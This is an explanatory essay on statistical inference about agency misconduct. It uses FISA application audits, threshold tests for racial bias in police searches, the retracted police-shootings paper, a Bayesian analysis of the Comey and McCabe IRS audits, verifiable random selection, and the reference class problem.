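Audits of the application files test whether what the government told the court was true. The FBI requires agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found significant errors or omissions in all four applications to monitor one American during the FBI's investigation of Russia and the Trump campaign. The inspector general then examined 29 other applications that the court had approved, to find out whether the problem was more widespread,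 and published the results in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021).

The Justice Department eventually reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of the 29 applications. It considered four material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision, but said none had undermined the case for surveillance. One application said the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that the target did so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. The inspector general did not judge which errors mattered, so the count of four is the department's assessment of its own mistakes.

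These errors show that the court's approval doesn't guarantee an application is accurate, but they are weak evidence that the judges were careless. Even a judge who read every page closely could not have known what the application left out. The audit also covered only approved applications, so it can't show what share of faulty ones the court caught.

The audit's error rate can't be applied to all applications, because the auditors chose the 29 by judgment rather than at random. The sample may have been worse than average. The FBI couldn't find the original supporting file for 4 of the 29, or 14%. When it then checked its files for more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 were missing or incomplete, or under 3%. A random sample of 29 would include four or more such cases less than one time in 100. But the larger group included targets who were not Americans, and the FBI may have kept their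 files differently.

### Why hit rates can mislead

A hit rate, the fraction of searches that find something, seems more useful than an approval rate because it depends on whether the decisions were right. Researchers look for racial bias by comparing hit rates between groups. This is an example of the outcome test, a method proposed by the economist Gary Becker that compares the results of decisions. If searches of black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the police seem to be searching black drivers on weaker evidence. An alternative called benchmarking compares how often police search each group, but it doesn't allow for differences in how often the groups carry drugs or weapons.

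*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which this inference fails. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance. Among black drivers, the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers can tell the types apart, and they search anyone with a chance above 10%. Their searches therefore find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the black drivers. The outcome test suggests bias against black drivers, although the officers applied the same rule to everyone.

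The test goes wrong because bias concerns the threshold, while the hit rate is an average over everyone an officer searches. The threshold is the lowest level of suspicion at which he will search somebody. Most of the people he searches are well above it, and how far above depends on the group.

The test can also miss bias. Suppose officers search white drivers whose chance of carrying contraband is above 10%, and black drivers whose chance is above 4%. All the white drivers they search have a 30% chance. Half the black drivers they search have a 5% chance and half have a 55% chance, which averages 30%. The hit rates are identical, but the officers would not have searched the black drivers with a 5% chance if they had been white.

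Simoiu and colleagues proposed a threshold test, which estimates the threshold directly. In their model, an officer who has stopped a driver uses everything he can see to judge the probability that the driver has contraband. Among drivers of one race stopped by one police department, these probabilities follow a curve with some average and spread. The officer searches if the probability is above the department's threshold for that race, and the search succeeds with that probability. The search rate is the share of these drivers whose probability is above the threshold, and the hit rate is the average probability among them.

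This leaves three unknowns for each race in each department (the average, the spread and the threshold) but only two known figures, the search rate and the hit rate, so many combinations of the unknowns can produce the same figures. In one invented case, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Those figures fit equally well with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would be bias against red drivers, or with thresholds of 30% and 25%, which would be bias against blue drivers.

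The researchers got round this by analysing many departments together. They assumed that the average and the spread each combine one component for the driver's race, which is the same in every department, with one for the department, which is the same for every race. With 100 departments and four racial groups, the 1,200 unknowns shrink to 606, while there are 800 known figures. The model can then estimate the thresholds. These are the results for 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014:

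| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for black and white drivers are close, but the estimated threshold for black drivers is half that for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests bias, while the threshold test finds little difference from white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which would indicate bias against white drivers under the outcome test. The threshold test instead suggests bias against black drivers, with estimated thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. A likely reason is that searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of black drivers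 as in stops of white drivers. Such searches usually succeed, so they raise the average hit rate without indicating where the threshold is.

*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) describes the threshold test as a hybrid of benchmarking and the outcome test, since it uses both search rates and hit rates. It improves on either method alone, but its results depend on the assumption about race and department components. The fitted model closely reproduced the real search and hit rates. That is reassuring but can't prove the assumption, because opposite biases can fit the same figures, as in the example of the red and blue drivers.

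The researchers also tested what happens if officers vary their thresholds at random from stop to stop, and the results hardly changed. Variation correlated with race would be a more serious problem. If officers search more readily at night, and black drivers make up a larger share of stops at night than during the day, then black drivers would face a lower average threshold even if every officer ignored race.

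### The retracted paper on police shootings

A hit rate at least has a denominator, the number of searches, but a 2019 paper in *PNAS* about fatal police shootings in the United States used data that contained only shootings. The psychologists David Johnson, Joseph Cesario and three colleagues collected information about the officers involved in the shootings of 2015. After allowing for each county's population and crime rates, they found no relationship between the race of the officers and the race of the people they killed. They concluded that "White officers are not more likely to shoot minority civilians than non-White officers". The claim appeared in major newspapers and in testimony to Congress.

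The quoted sentence is about the probability that an officer shoots someone, given that person's race. The data could show only the probability that a person was of a given race, given that an officer had shot them. This is the inverse error, and Knox and Mummolo, in *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence*, used Bayes' theorem to show what was missing. For white officers, and leaving out other circumstances, the theorem gives:

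P(shot | minority civilian, white officer) = P(minority civilian | shot, white officer) × P(shot | white officer) / P(minority civilian | white officer)

The paper had estimated only the first term on the right. The second is how often white officers shoot anyone at all, and the denominator is the share of their encounters that are with minority civilians. An invented example shows how much these can matter:

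| | White officers | Minority officers |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with minority civilians | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Encounters with white civilians | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Minority civilians shot | 4 | 4 |
| White civilians shot | 6 | 6 |
| Minority share of people shot | 40% | 40% |
| Minority civilians shot per 10,000 encounters | 4 | 1 |

In this example, white officers are four times as likely as minority officers to shoot a minority civilian they encounter, but a study of the shootings alone would find that the officers' race made no difference. With other numbers of encounters, minority officers could be the more likely to shoot.

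The paper also reported "anti-White disparities", because a person shot was much less likely to be Black than white, even after statistical adjustments. Ulrich Schimmack and Rickard Carlsson objected in another letter to the journal that most Americans are white, so most of the people shot should be white too. Johnson's group replied that they had used population and crime rates to control for differences in contact with the police. Knox and Mummolo maintained that such controls did not solve the problem, because the study had not counted encounters in which nobody was shot.

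*PNAS* first rejected Knox and Mummolo's criticism, then accepted it on appeal, according to Princeton SPIA (2020), the public affairs school at their university. The journal published the criticism in January 2020 and a correction to the study in April. The correction, quoted in Retraction Watch's *A study finding no evidence of racial bias in police shootings* (2020), replaced the sentence about white officers with one about the race of people already shot, but said that the findings still stood. Knox and Mummolo called the correction inadequate because the paper still drew conclusions about racial bias and about whether hiring more diverse officers would help.

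In July the researchers asked for a retraction. Cesario and Johnson (2020), in *Statement on the retraction of “Officer characteristics and racial disparities”*, wrote that they had been "careless when describing the inferences that could be made". They still considered their data and methods valid for the narrower question of who gets shot, but said that people kept misusing the paper, and named articles by Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Mac Donald, in *I Cited Their Study, So They Disavowed It*, accused them of retracting the paper only because she had cited it. Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020) reports that they then removed her name from the statement and denied any political motive. The original sentence didn't follow from the data, whatever their motive for the retraction.

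The right denominator is still disputed. Cesario and Johnson write that police shoot Black Americans more often than would be expected from their share of the population, but not from their share of violent crime, at least in the 90–95% of fatal shootings where the person was an immediate threat. Using violent crime as the denominator assumes that it is a good guide to how often each group has dangerous encounters with the police, and relies on crime figures that may partly reflect where the police look for crime. Better data would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about proxies, and Cesario and Johnson call for records of encounters in which officers did not use force.

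### People whom officers saw but did not stop

Records of police stops can show how often stops lead to force, because they include the many that ended without it, but they leave out everyone whom officers saw and decided not to stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that if officers are biased in choosing whom to stop, the records can hide bias in how they treat the people they stop.

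Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians who behave the same way. In each group, 100 people do something seriously suspicious, and officers stop them all. Officers also stop another 100 minority civilians for trivial things they would ignore in a white person. They use force against 20 of the white civilians they stop, 30 of the seriously suspicious minority civilians, and 5 of the minority civilians stopped for something trivial.

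| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| People seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People stopped | 100 | 200 |
| People subjected to force | 20 | 35 |
| Force as a share of stops | 20% | 17.5% |
| Force as a share of people seen | 2% | 3.5% |

Officers used force more often against minority civilians than against white civilians who behaved the same way. The records seem to show that officers treat minority civilians slightly more gently, because they contain only the stops. Those stops include harmless minority civilians whom officers should not have stopped, which lowers the average rate of force against minority civilians.

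Knox and colleagues applied this reasoning to New York's records of street stops from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had used to study police force. If they had ignored bias in the stops, they would have estimated that police handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. After correcting for that bias, they estimated about 56,000. The correction also raised their estimate of the discriminatory share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians from 10% to 39%.

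The correction requires the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the person had been white, which can't be found in the records. In the invented example, this share is half. The article took it from separate research and gave it as 32% for Black civilians in one set of comparisons. The researchers later published a *Corrigendum* about the values behind those comparisons. They assumed that officers never stop someone only because that person is white, and they caution that some of their assumptions are hard to verify.

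Other statisticians disagreed about which question to ask. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) describes a 2022 reply in which researchers defined the effect of race on force only among encounters that had already led to a stop. If the records in the example showed which stops were serious, an analyst could compare those and find force in 30% of minority cases and 20% of white cases, without data on people officers didn't stop. The comparison is useful, but it depends on having those records, answers a narrower question, and leaves out the 100 trivial stops, for which there are no white cases to compare.

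In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) examine the correction's further assumption that all encounters in the same setting, such as a particular patrol area and time of day, are equally likely to be with a minority civilian. But officers on the same beat can choose different streets. Suppose one officer uses force in 30% of encounters and another in 10%, regardless of the civilian's race. Each has 100 encounters. The first spends more time on streets with more minority residents, so 60 of his encounters are with minority civilians, compared with 40 of the second officer's. Together they use force against 22% of the minority civilians they meet and 18% of the white ones.

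The researchers measure this by how much the odds of meeting a minority civilian can vary between encounters in the same setting. In the example, the odds are 60 to 40 for one officer and 40 to 60 for the other, a difference of a factor of 2.25. A factor of 1 would mean the assumption holds exactly. The researchers reanalysed the New York records with different values for this factor and for the amount of bias in stops.

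With plausible amounts of bias in stops, they found a substantial racial disparity in force, as Knox and colleagues had. But even a small departure from a factor of 1 could explain the disparity without discrimination in the use of force. Census data showed that most patrol areas are mixed enough to allow such a departure. That doesn't show it happened, and the records can't either, because they leave out the people officers passed without stopping. If it did happen, race could still be the reason, since an officer who associates minority residents with crime may choose to patrol the streets where they live.

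## How likely is it that an agency singled someone out?

People often accuse an agency based on one or two cases, far fewer than the thousands used in studies of police stops. In July 2022 The New York Times reported that the IRS had audited both James Comey and Andrew McCabe under a rare, intensive program for which the agency says it selects people at random. Comey was director of the FBI and McCabe was his deputy when the bureau began investigating Russia and the Trump campaign. President Trump fired Comey in May 2017, and the Justice Department fired McCabe the following year. The IRS audited Comey's tax return for 2017 and McCabe's for 2019. Neither man knew about the other's audit until a reporter told him.

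McCabe said the coincidence "really is almost impossible statistically" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, tweeted, "No coincidence, for sure. Odds are 30,000 to 1" (Salon, 2022).

### What were the odds?

The audits are part of the National Research Program, which the IRS uses to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formulas that pick returns for ordinary audits. The sample has to represent everybody, so auditors go line by line through the returns of people nobody suspects. The Washington Examiner's *Watchdog finds no wrongdoing in Comey and McCabe getting picked for audits* reports that the Comeys paid about $5,000 in accountants' fees and sent the IRS a Christmas card to show that they had children. They had overpaid and got $347 back.

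The IRS chose 5,000 of the 153 million returns for 2017, or 1 in 30,600, and 8,000 of the 154 million for 2019, or 1 in 19,250. These figures are from a later Times story, published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Trump wanted IRS investigations of foes, top aide says*. If every return had the same chance, the probability of picking Comey for 2017 and McCabe for 2019 was the product of the two rates, or 1 in 589 million. The probability of picking both men, each for either year, was about 1 in 140 million. A Times analysis put the odds at about 1 in 82 million, according to Tax Notes' *Former IRS Officials Skeptical of Foul Play in Comey, McCabe Audits* (2022).

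Tribe's 30,000 to 1 is roughly the odds against the IRS picking one average taxpayer in one year. He treated it as the odds against coincidence, which is the inverse error. The IRS picked about 5,000 returns for 2017, and the same odds applied to everyone who filed one. Keith Fogg, a retired Harvard law professor who once worked for the IRS's chief counsel, told Harvard Law School that his first client there, a part-time school bus driver, had faced one of these audits. The odds alone are no reason to think the IRS singled out the driver.

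The larger problem with all these figures is that the IRS doesn't give every return the same chance of being picked. It sorts returns into groups and draws at random within each, taking a larger share of some groups than of others. If 100,000 people had an unusual mix of high incomes, an even draw at the 2017 rate would pick about three of them, too few to learn anything from. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* calls the selection "semi-random".

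The IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), later found that people with higher incomes were more likely to be in the sample. In the groups the IRS sampled most heavily, the selection rate was 1 in 138 for 2017 and 1 in 202 for 2019, according to Law&Crime's *IRS Watchdog Clears Ex-Commissioner of Impropriety in 'Random' Audits of Trump Foes*. Multiplying those rates gives 1 in 27,876, about 21,000 times as likely as 1 in 589 million.

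Both men had begun to earn more, and in less usual ways, after they lost their jobs. Comey wrote two lucrative books and gave paid speeches, and McCabe joined CNN. Hot Air's *Those suspicious IRS audits of Comey and McCabe…* (2022) recounts that tax experts and former IRS officials told The Washington Post this made both men far more likely to be picked. So the firings may have led to the audits without anyone at the IRS intending it. But neither man's sampling group is public, so the probability could be almost anywhere between the two extremes. Even 1 in 27,876 may be too high if the rates describe the IRS's first draw, because the IRS later dropped more than half of those returns.

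### How many coincidences would have looked as bad?

These calculations all concern two particular men, whom people singled out only after hearing about the audits. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Unlikely Is It That the Audits of Comey and McCabe Were a Coincidence?* quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who described the problem as finding how likely something that has already happened would be in some counterfactual universe. The answer depends on which outcomes count as the same thing. Eric Rescorla, a computer security engineer, points out in Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* that Trump disliked a lot of people, so the IRS was much more likely to pick some of them than to pick these two.

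John Kelly, Trump's chief of staff until the end of 2018, later named seven people whom he said Trump had wanted the government to investigate. They included Comey, McCabe, Hillary Clinton and the former CIA director John Brennan. The newspapers would presumably have found audits of Clinton and Brennan suspicious too. The table is an illustration, in which everyone has the same chance of an audit and the list of 50 prominent opponents is invented:

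| What would have counted as the coincidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 200 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comey for 2017 and McCabe for 2019 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400 million |
| Two or more audits among Kelly's seven, over both years | 1 in 460 | 1 in 4.4 million |
| Two or more audits among 50 opponents, over both years | 9% | 1 in 80,000 |

Fifty opponents have 100 chances of being audited over two years, one per person per year. If the audit rate is 1 in 200 a year, the average number of audits for the whole group is one half, so two or more isn't remarkable. Two or more would be remarkable at a rate of 1 in 20,000, even among 50 people.

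Anyone who calculates the probability of a broader event under chance has to do the same under targeting. An official seeking revenge on 50 people would be unlikely to choose these two for these exact years, so the exact pattern is improbable under either explanation. But Comey and McCabe were near the top of any list of Trump's enemies, so such an official would be more likely to choose them than two names from the bottom. That is a good reason to find their audits more suspicious than the last row suggests.

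It would help to know how many of the others the IRS audited. In a November 2022 letter published by the Ways and Means Democrats, Richard Neal, who chaired the House tax-writing committee, asked the IRS whether it had selected anyone on Kelly's list for an audit or similar check between 2017 and 2022. If the IRS had audited five of the seven under the research program, it would be very hard to believe that this happened by chance, even if each person had a 1 in 200 chance of being selected.

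### The prior, and what targeting would look like

Every figure so far is the probability of the audits if the draw was random. To apply Bayes' theorem, we also need the prior probability that someone was using these audits against Trump's opponents, and the probability of two such audits if someone was.

Kelly's account, which came out in November 2022, raises the prior. He said Trump had repeatedly told him to "get the IRS on" Comey and McCabe. Trump's spokesperson called this "total fiction". A president had also tried to use the IRS this way before. Don't Mess With Taxes' *Tax committee chair seeks investigation into IRS leaders’ knowledge of Comey, McCabe* describes a 1971 recording in which Richard Nixon told aides he wanted a "ruthless" IRS commissioner.

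But a president who wanted someone audited would have difficulty arranging it. Federal law forbids the president and his staff to request an audit, even indirectly, and the IRS has tens of thousands of employees but only two political appointees. Fogg was confident that if Trump had asked the commissioner, Charles Rettig, to audit the two men, Rettig would have "shown him the door". He accepted, however, that someone with access to the system and a political motive could have arranged it. Kelly believed he had talked Trump out of the idea while working for him, but the IRS notified both men of their audits after Kelly had left. Any probability estimated from such a history depends on which presidents and which abuses one counts.

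The probability of this pattern if someone was targeted is also hard to judge. Tax lawyers call the research audit "an autopsy without the benefit of death", so someone who wanted to make an enemy suffer might choose it and use its randomness as an excuse. But they would have to rig a random selection, which an ordinary audit would not require. Mark Mazur, a former head of IRS research, told Tax Notes that the program was designed so that outside auditors could reproduce its selections, so anyone who rigged one as a favour for the president would risk being caught.

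The timing also fits poorly with deliberate targeting. Rettig took office in October 2018, about eight months after the IRS began selecting returns for 2017. McCabe learned of his audit in 2021, after Trump left office. Hot Air asks why anyone carrying out a vendetta would have spaced the audits two years apart and continued once Trump was gone.

Suppose that targeting, if it happened, had a 50% chance of producing two or more research audits among the 50 opponents. The table gives the posterior probability of targeting for several priors and audit rates:

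| Prior probability of targeting | Audit rate 1 in 200 | Audit rate 1 in 2,000 | Audit rate 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 4% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 29% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 81% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 38% | 98% | 99.98% |

So two people could agree on the facts and the theorem and still be nearly certain of opposite conclusions. If targeting had only a 10% chance of producing the pattern, the 81% in the middle column would fall to 46%. In the first column, the two audits would then be almost as likely by chance (9%) as under targeting (10%), so they would give almost no reason for suspicion.

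Someone who doesn't know the audit rate should average the probabilities of the coincidence and then apply the theorem, rather than average the three columns. If she thinks the three rates equally likely, the chance of two or more random audits is about 3%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is 1 in 200. With a prior of 1 in 100, the probability of targeting is then 14%, much nearer to the first column than to the others. A serious possibility that the IRS samples such people heavily therefore weakens the evidence of targeting a great deal, even if it is unconfirmed.

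### What the inspector general found

Rettig and members of Congress asked TIGTA to investigate, and it published its report in December 2022. According to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023), the inspectors found that the IRS had made the key decisions before it drew the original samples, that its programs put returns in the right groups, and that the code contained nothing that would force a particular person into an audit. They concluded that the original draws were random. They also interviewed Rettig, who denied any part in choosing people for audits.

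The strongest check, described in The Trusted Professional's *TIGTA Report*, was to repeat the draw. A program that draws random numbers starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same draw. In July 2022 a contractor who had not been involved in the original selections reran them from the recorded seeds. IRS officials and the contractor compared the new selections with the originals return by return and found that they matched.

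The inspectors did find two faults. The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits* reports that a programming error dating from 2010 had made the software reuse parts of its list of random numbers, so the IRS picked some returns in place of others it should have picked. The second fault left more room for cheating. The IRS lacked the resources for all the audits, so it cut its samples from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000. (These counts don't match the 5,000 and 8,000 audits that the Times reported.) Staff used new seeds for the cut and didn't write them down beforehand, so someone could have tried one seed after another until a particular return stayed in.

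Trying different seeds until one kept a particular man in would have been easy. If the cut treated all returns alike, each seed would keep about 37% of them, so it would take about three tries on average. Eric Toder, another former head of IRS research, told The Hill that nobody could rule this out, but that he was "99.99 percent sure" there had been no foul play. Tax lawyers at Chamberlain Hrdlicka (2022) wrote that the report did not fully clear the selection process. TIGTA referred the matter to its own investigators, according to the Times.

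The gap matters less than it seems to, because someone who cheated at the cut could only have kept men whom the original draw had already picked. The probability that the draw would pick both men is the same whether or not someone cheated later, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Cheating could explain only why both men stayed in, which had about a 13% chance of happening without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 7.4, which would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 for this kind of cheating to only about 0.7%. This assumes that both men were in the original samples, which outsiders can't confirm because the public version of the report names neither of them.

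How much the rest of the report should change someone's belief depends on how likely its findings would be if someone had rigged the original draw. If an official had slipped a name into the sample, repeating the draw would probably have exposed it. Suppose the repeat would catch 95% of such cheating and never raise a false alarm. A match would then divide the odds of a rigged draw by 20. Someone who had thought rigging was 81% likely would now think it 17% likely, and someone who had started at 29% would drop to 2%. A person who distrusts the IRS officials who helped with the comparison should lower their estimate less. Rettig's denial is much weaker evidence than the repeat, because he would probably have denied rigging whether or not it happened.

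The report also gave the sampling rates. A reader who had assumed that every taxpayer had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of selection now had reason to move towards the left of the table, even if she put no weight on TIGTA's finding of no misconduct.

### Wittes, Sanchez and the risk to one person

Low odds of being singled out can also make people too trusting. In a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, the legal writer Benjamin Wittes said he was "remarkably confident" that the NSA was not illicitly wiretapping him. Julian Sanchez, who writes about surveillance and privacy, replied that the effect on the two of them was beside the point. Sanchez wrote that, as a white man, he was also confident he could have walked through Brooklyn without the police stopping and frisking him, and that this was in a sense the problem.

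Suppose the NSA were illegally wiretapping 100 Americans out of 300 million. The average American's risk would be 1 in 3 million, so Wittes could be right to feel safe even if the agency were breaking the law. He would almost certainly be safe whether or not the NSA abused its powers, which means his safety has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and provides almost no evidence about how the agency behaves.

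The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly. Sanchez suggested asking a Pakistani-American who protests against American targeted killings, perhaps with activists abroad, whether he felt as confident. Surveillance can also harm people the agency isn't watching. If the FBI had "neutralized" Martin Luther King early in his career, many people besides King would have suffered. Sanchez also cited a survey in which many writers reported censoring themselves after learning how much the government could monitor. Those costs would be real even if Wittes was right about the NSA. Sanchez allowed that Wittes's remark was probably mostly a rhetorical flourish.

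### A random draw that anyone can check

The IRS makes its random draws in private, so it took an official investigation to test the suspicion about Comey and McCabe. On his blog, Educated Guesswork, Rescorla worked out how an agency could prove to outsiders that a draw was fair. He warned that nobody had yet analysed the design and that it might have serious flaws.

In the simplest version, the IRS publishes a numbered list of taxpayers, the program that will pick from it, and a rule for getting the seed from something nobody can predict or control, such as a future lottery result. It must publish all three before anyone knows the seed. Anybody can then run the program and get the same names. But this would reveal who faced an audit and, if the IRS sampled the rich more heavily, who was rich.

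Someone could still find Alice on the list even if the IRS hid the names by putting each taxpayer's name and Social Security number through a hash function, which turns text into a code that nobody can reverse. There are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a snoop could hash her name with every one and look for a matching code.

To stop this, the IRS could mix a different secret number into each entry before hashing it. If the draw picked Alice, the IRS would show her the secret for her entry, and she could check that it produced the code on the list. But the IRS could now cheat by entering Alice a thousand times with a thousand different secrets. The codes would all look different, and the IRS would show her only the secret for the one that was picked.

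Rescorla's solution is a verifiable random function. The IRS makes all the codes with one secret key, which can produce only one code for each taxpayer. The key also produces a proof for each code, which anyone can check with a matching public key. Alice can then confirm that the chosen code is hers, and the IRS can't enter her under a second one.

The IRS would still need to sample some people more heavily, which it could do by giving them extra numbered entries, such as Alice 1 and Alice 2. If the draw picked Alice 3 when Alice was entitled to only two entries, she could object. But she would have to know how many entries she was entitled to, so the IRS would have to tell her something about the selection factors it now keeps secret. To match the real rates for 2017, someone in the group sampled at 1 in 138 would need about 220 times as many entries as someone sampled at the average rate.

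If people don't trust a lottery for the seed, several organisations can create the seed together. Each chooses a random number and publishes a coded commitment to it. They reveal and combine the numbers only after all the commitments are public. Without the commitments, the last organisation to publish could try different numbers until it liked the result, much as someone at the IRS could have done when the agency cut its samples. The seed is random as long as at least one organisation chooses honestly and doesn't share its number early.

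Rescorla found one gap he couldn't easily close. The IRS could leave someone off the list, and no outsider would notice because the codes hide the names. It could also pick someone fairly and then not audit them, which only an internal check would reveal. Comey could have used the system to confirm that his selection was random, but nobody could have used it to confirm that Trump's allies were on the list.

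## Which past cases give the base rate for an agency's conduct?

In the tax audit case, the prior probability of targeting depended on which presidents and which abuses one counted. Anyone who wants a base rate for an agency's conduct has the same difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. An agency belongs to many groups, and misconduct is more common in some than in others.

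Suppose a protest group suspects an intelligence service of unlawfully watching it. In this invented record, a bad year is one in which a service is known to have unlawfully watched some political group:

| Reference class | Years counted | Bad years | Rate | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services in all democracies | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 13% to 17% |
| This service | 50 | 15 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
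| This service since its last reform | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| This service under the present government | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 84% |

The group's lawyer could cite 30% and the service's lawyer 5%, and neither would be misquoting the record.

None of these rates is the probability that the service is watching this particular group. If it watches 10 of the country's 500 political groups in a bad year, a 30% chance of a bad year gives the average group a 0.6% chance of being watched. The chance also varies between groups, so one that blockades air bases should compare itself with others that do the same.

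### Narrow classes and thin records

The logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. The usual advice comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". In the table, each class is narrower than the one above it but has fewer years to count, and the range for the last class is too wide to be useful.

Sometimes a case belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, quotes a puzzle about Jones, who is a Texan and a philosopher. In the puzzle, 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin calls this problem unsolved. An outsider would face it when judging a service that has strict judges and a government that threatens its opponents. Strict judges usually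 go with little abuse and such governments with a lot, but there may be no record of services that had both.

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a reference class arises for every interpretation of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency. If a probability is a physical tendency, we have to specify which conditions produce the tendency. If it is a degree of belief, a person can start from any number she likes, but she has to choose which statistics to use once she wants statistics to guide her belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts Hájek's conclusion and adds that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which objective facts should constrain it.

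*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem of choosing which past cases to use shrinks for predictions about many people but remains for a single case. A benefit office that judges thousands of claimants can group them in several ways and see which grouping predicts fraud best, but an outsider judging one intelligence service can't run that test.

### Can statistics choose the class?

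American courts faced this problem when sentencing Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at New York's JFK airport in December 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. His sentence depended on how much he had carried across all eight of his trips. The prosecution's expert used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the airport. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, he calculated that Shonubi had almost certainly smuggled at least 2,090 grams on the seven earlier trips.

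Shonubi also collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge. Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson asked in 2001 why the court should compare him with drug smugglers and not with toll collectors. Smugglers are obviously the better choice, but it is harder to state a rule that selects them and also settles closer cases. Another expert objected that smugglers might carry more as they gained experience and be more likely to get caught with larger loads, which would make the 117 a poor guide to earlier trips. The records didn't show how many trips each smuggler had made.

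Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposed treating the choice of class as a choice between statistical models. A class that is too broad ignores useful information, while one that is too narrow mistakes chance variation for a pattern. Statisticians have formulas for balancing the two. A common one, Akaike's criterion, gives each model this score, and the lowest score wins:

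score = 2 × (number of rates estimated) − 2 × log(probability of the record under those rates)

Here is how it works for the 50 years of the invented service, which had 14 bad years in the 30 before its reform and one in the 20 since:

| Model | Rates estimated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all 50 years | 1 | 63.1 |
| Separate rates before and after the reform | 2 | 53.4 |
| A further rate for the present government | 3 | 55.2 |

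The criterion favours splitting the record once, at the reform, which would make the base rate 5%. This is better than choosing by instinct, but the calculation treats the years as independent. If the 14 early bad years were all part of one long programme, the record contains one programme before the reform and one after it, which is little evidence that the reform worked.

Cheng thought finding the best possible reference class might be impossible, but said a court needs only to decide which side's proposed class is better. Franklin considered this approach workable but preferred to identify the features of a case that correlate with the outcome and use the cases that share all of them. Both methods need many comparable cases, such as the hundreds of sales available to a house valuer. A country has only a few intelligence services and a handful of reforms to compare.

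Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, doubted that formal models could explain much about the value of legal evidence. They argued that no reference class is naturally the correct one, and that the choice of class affects the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. For example, the strength of a DNA match depends on how common the profile is in the population chosen for comparison. Rhee (2007), in *Probability, Policy and the Problem of Reference Class*, called the objectivity gained from such statistics "illusory".

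In reply, Dale Nance conceded in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) that the problem is everywhere, but denied that it rules out formal analysis, which can include judgment. This seems right, since someone who picks the class "since the reform" has to defend the claim that the reform changed how the service behaves, and others can look for evidence against it. In *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, Steele and Colyvan (2023) suggest treating doubt about the model as a further uncertainty, so a 95% figure from a questionable model may not justify 95% confidence. For the invented service, a cautious outsider could calculate with both 5% and 30% and see whether her conclusion changes.

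Kotsoglou (2022) argues in *The Specific Evidence Rule* that science can't settle whether a court should judge an individual by group statistics. He considers it a political decision that depends on how much a legal system values personal autonomy. Respect for autonomy is a good reason not to convict a person because of the people he associates with. It is a much weaker reason when the accused is an agency, which has no personal autonomy, although its officials do.

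### Forty years without a known abuse

Some agencies have no known abuses to count. Suppose a service has existed for 40 years and nobody has shown that it unlawfully watched a political group. Dividing 0 by 40 gives a base rate of zero, and under Bayes' theorem no evidence can raise a starting probability of zero. The CIA's analysts ran into this problem with Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. If every possible rate was equally likely beforehand, and the event happened in s of n years, the probability that it happens next year is:

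(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If an agency has had no abuses in 40 years, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/42, or 2.4%. Efron's objection to Laplace applies here too, since not knowing the rate of abuse doesn't make every rate equally likely.

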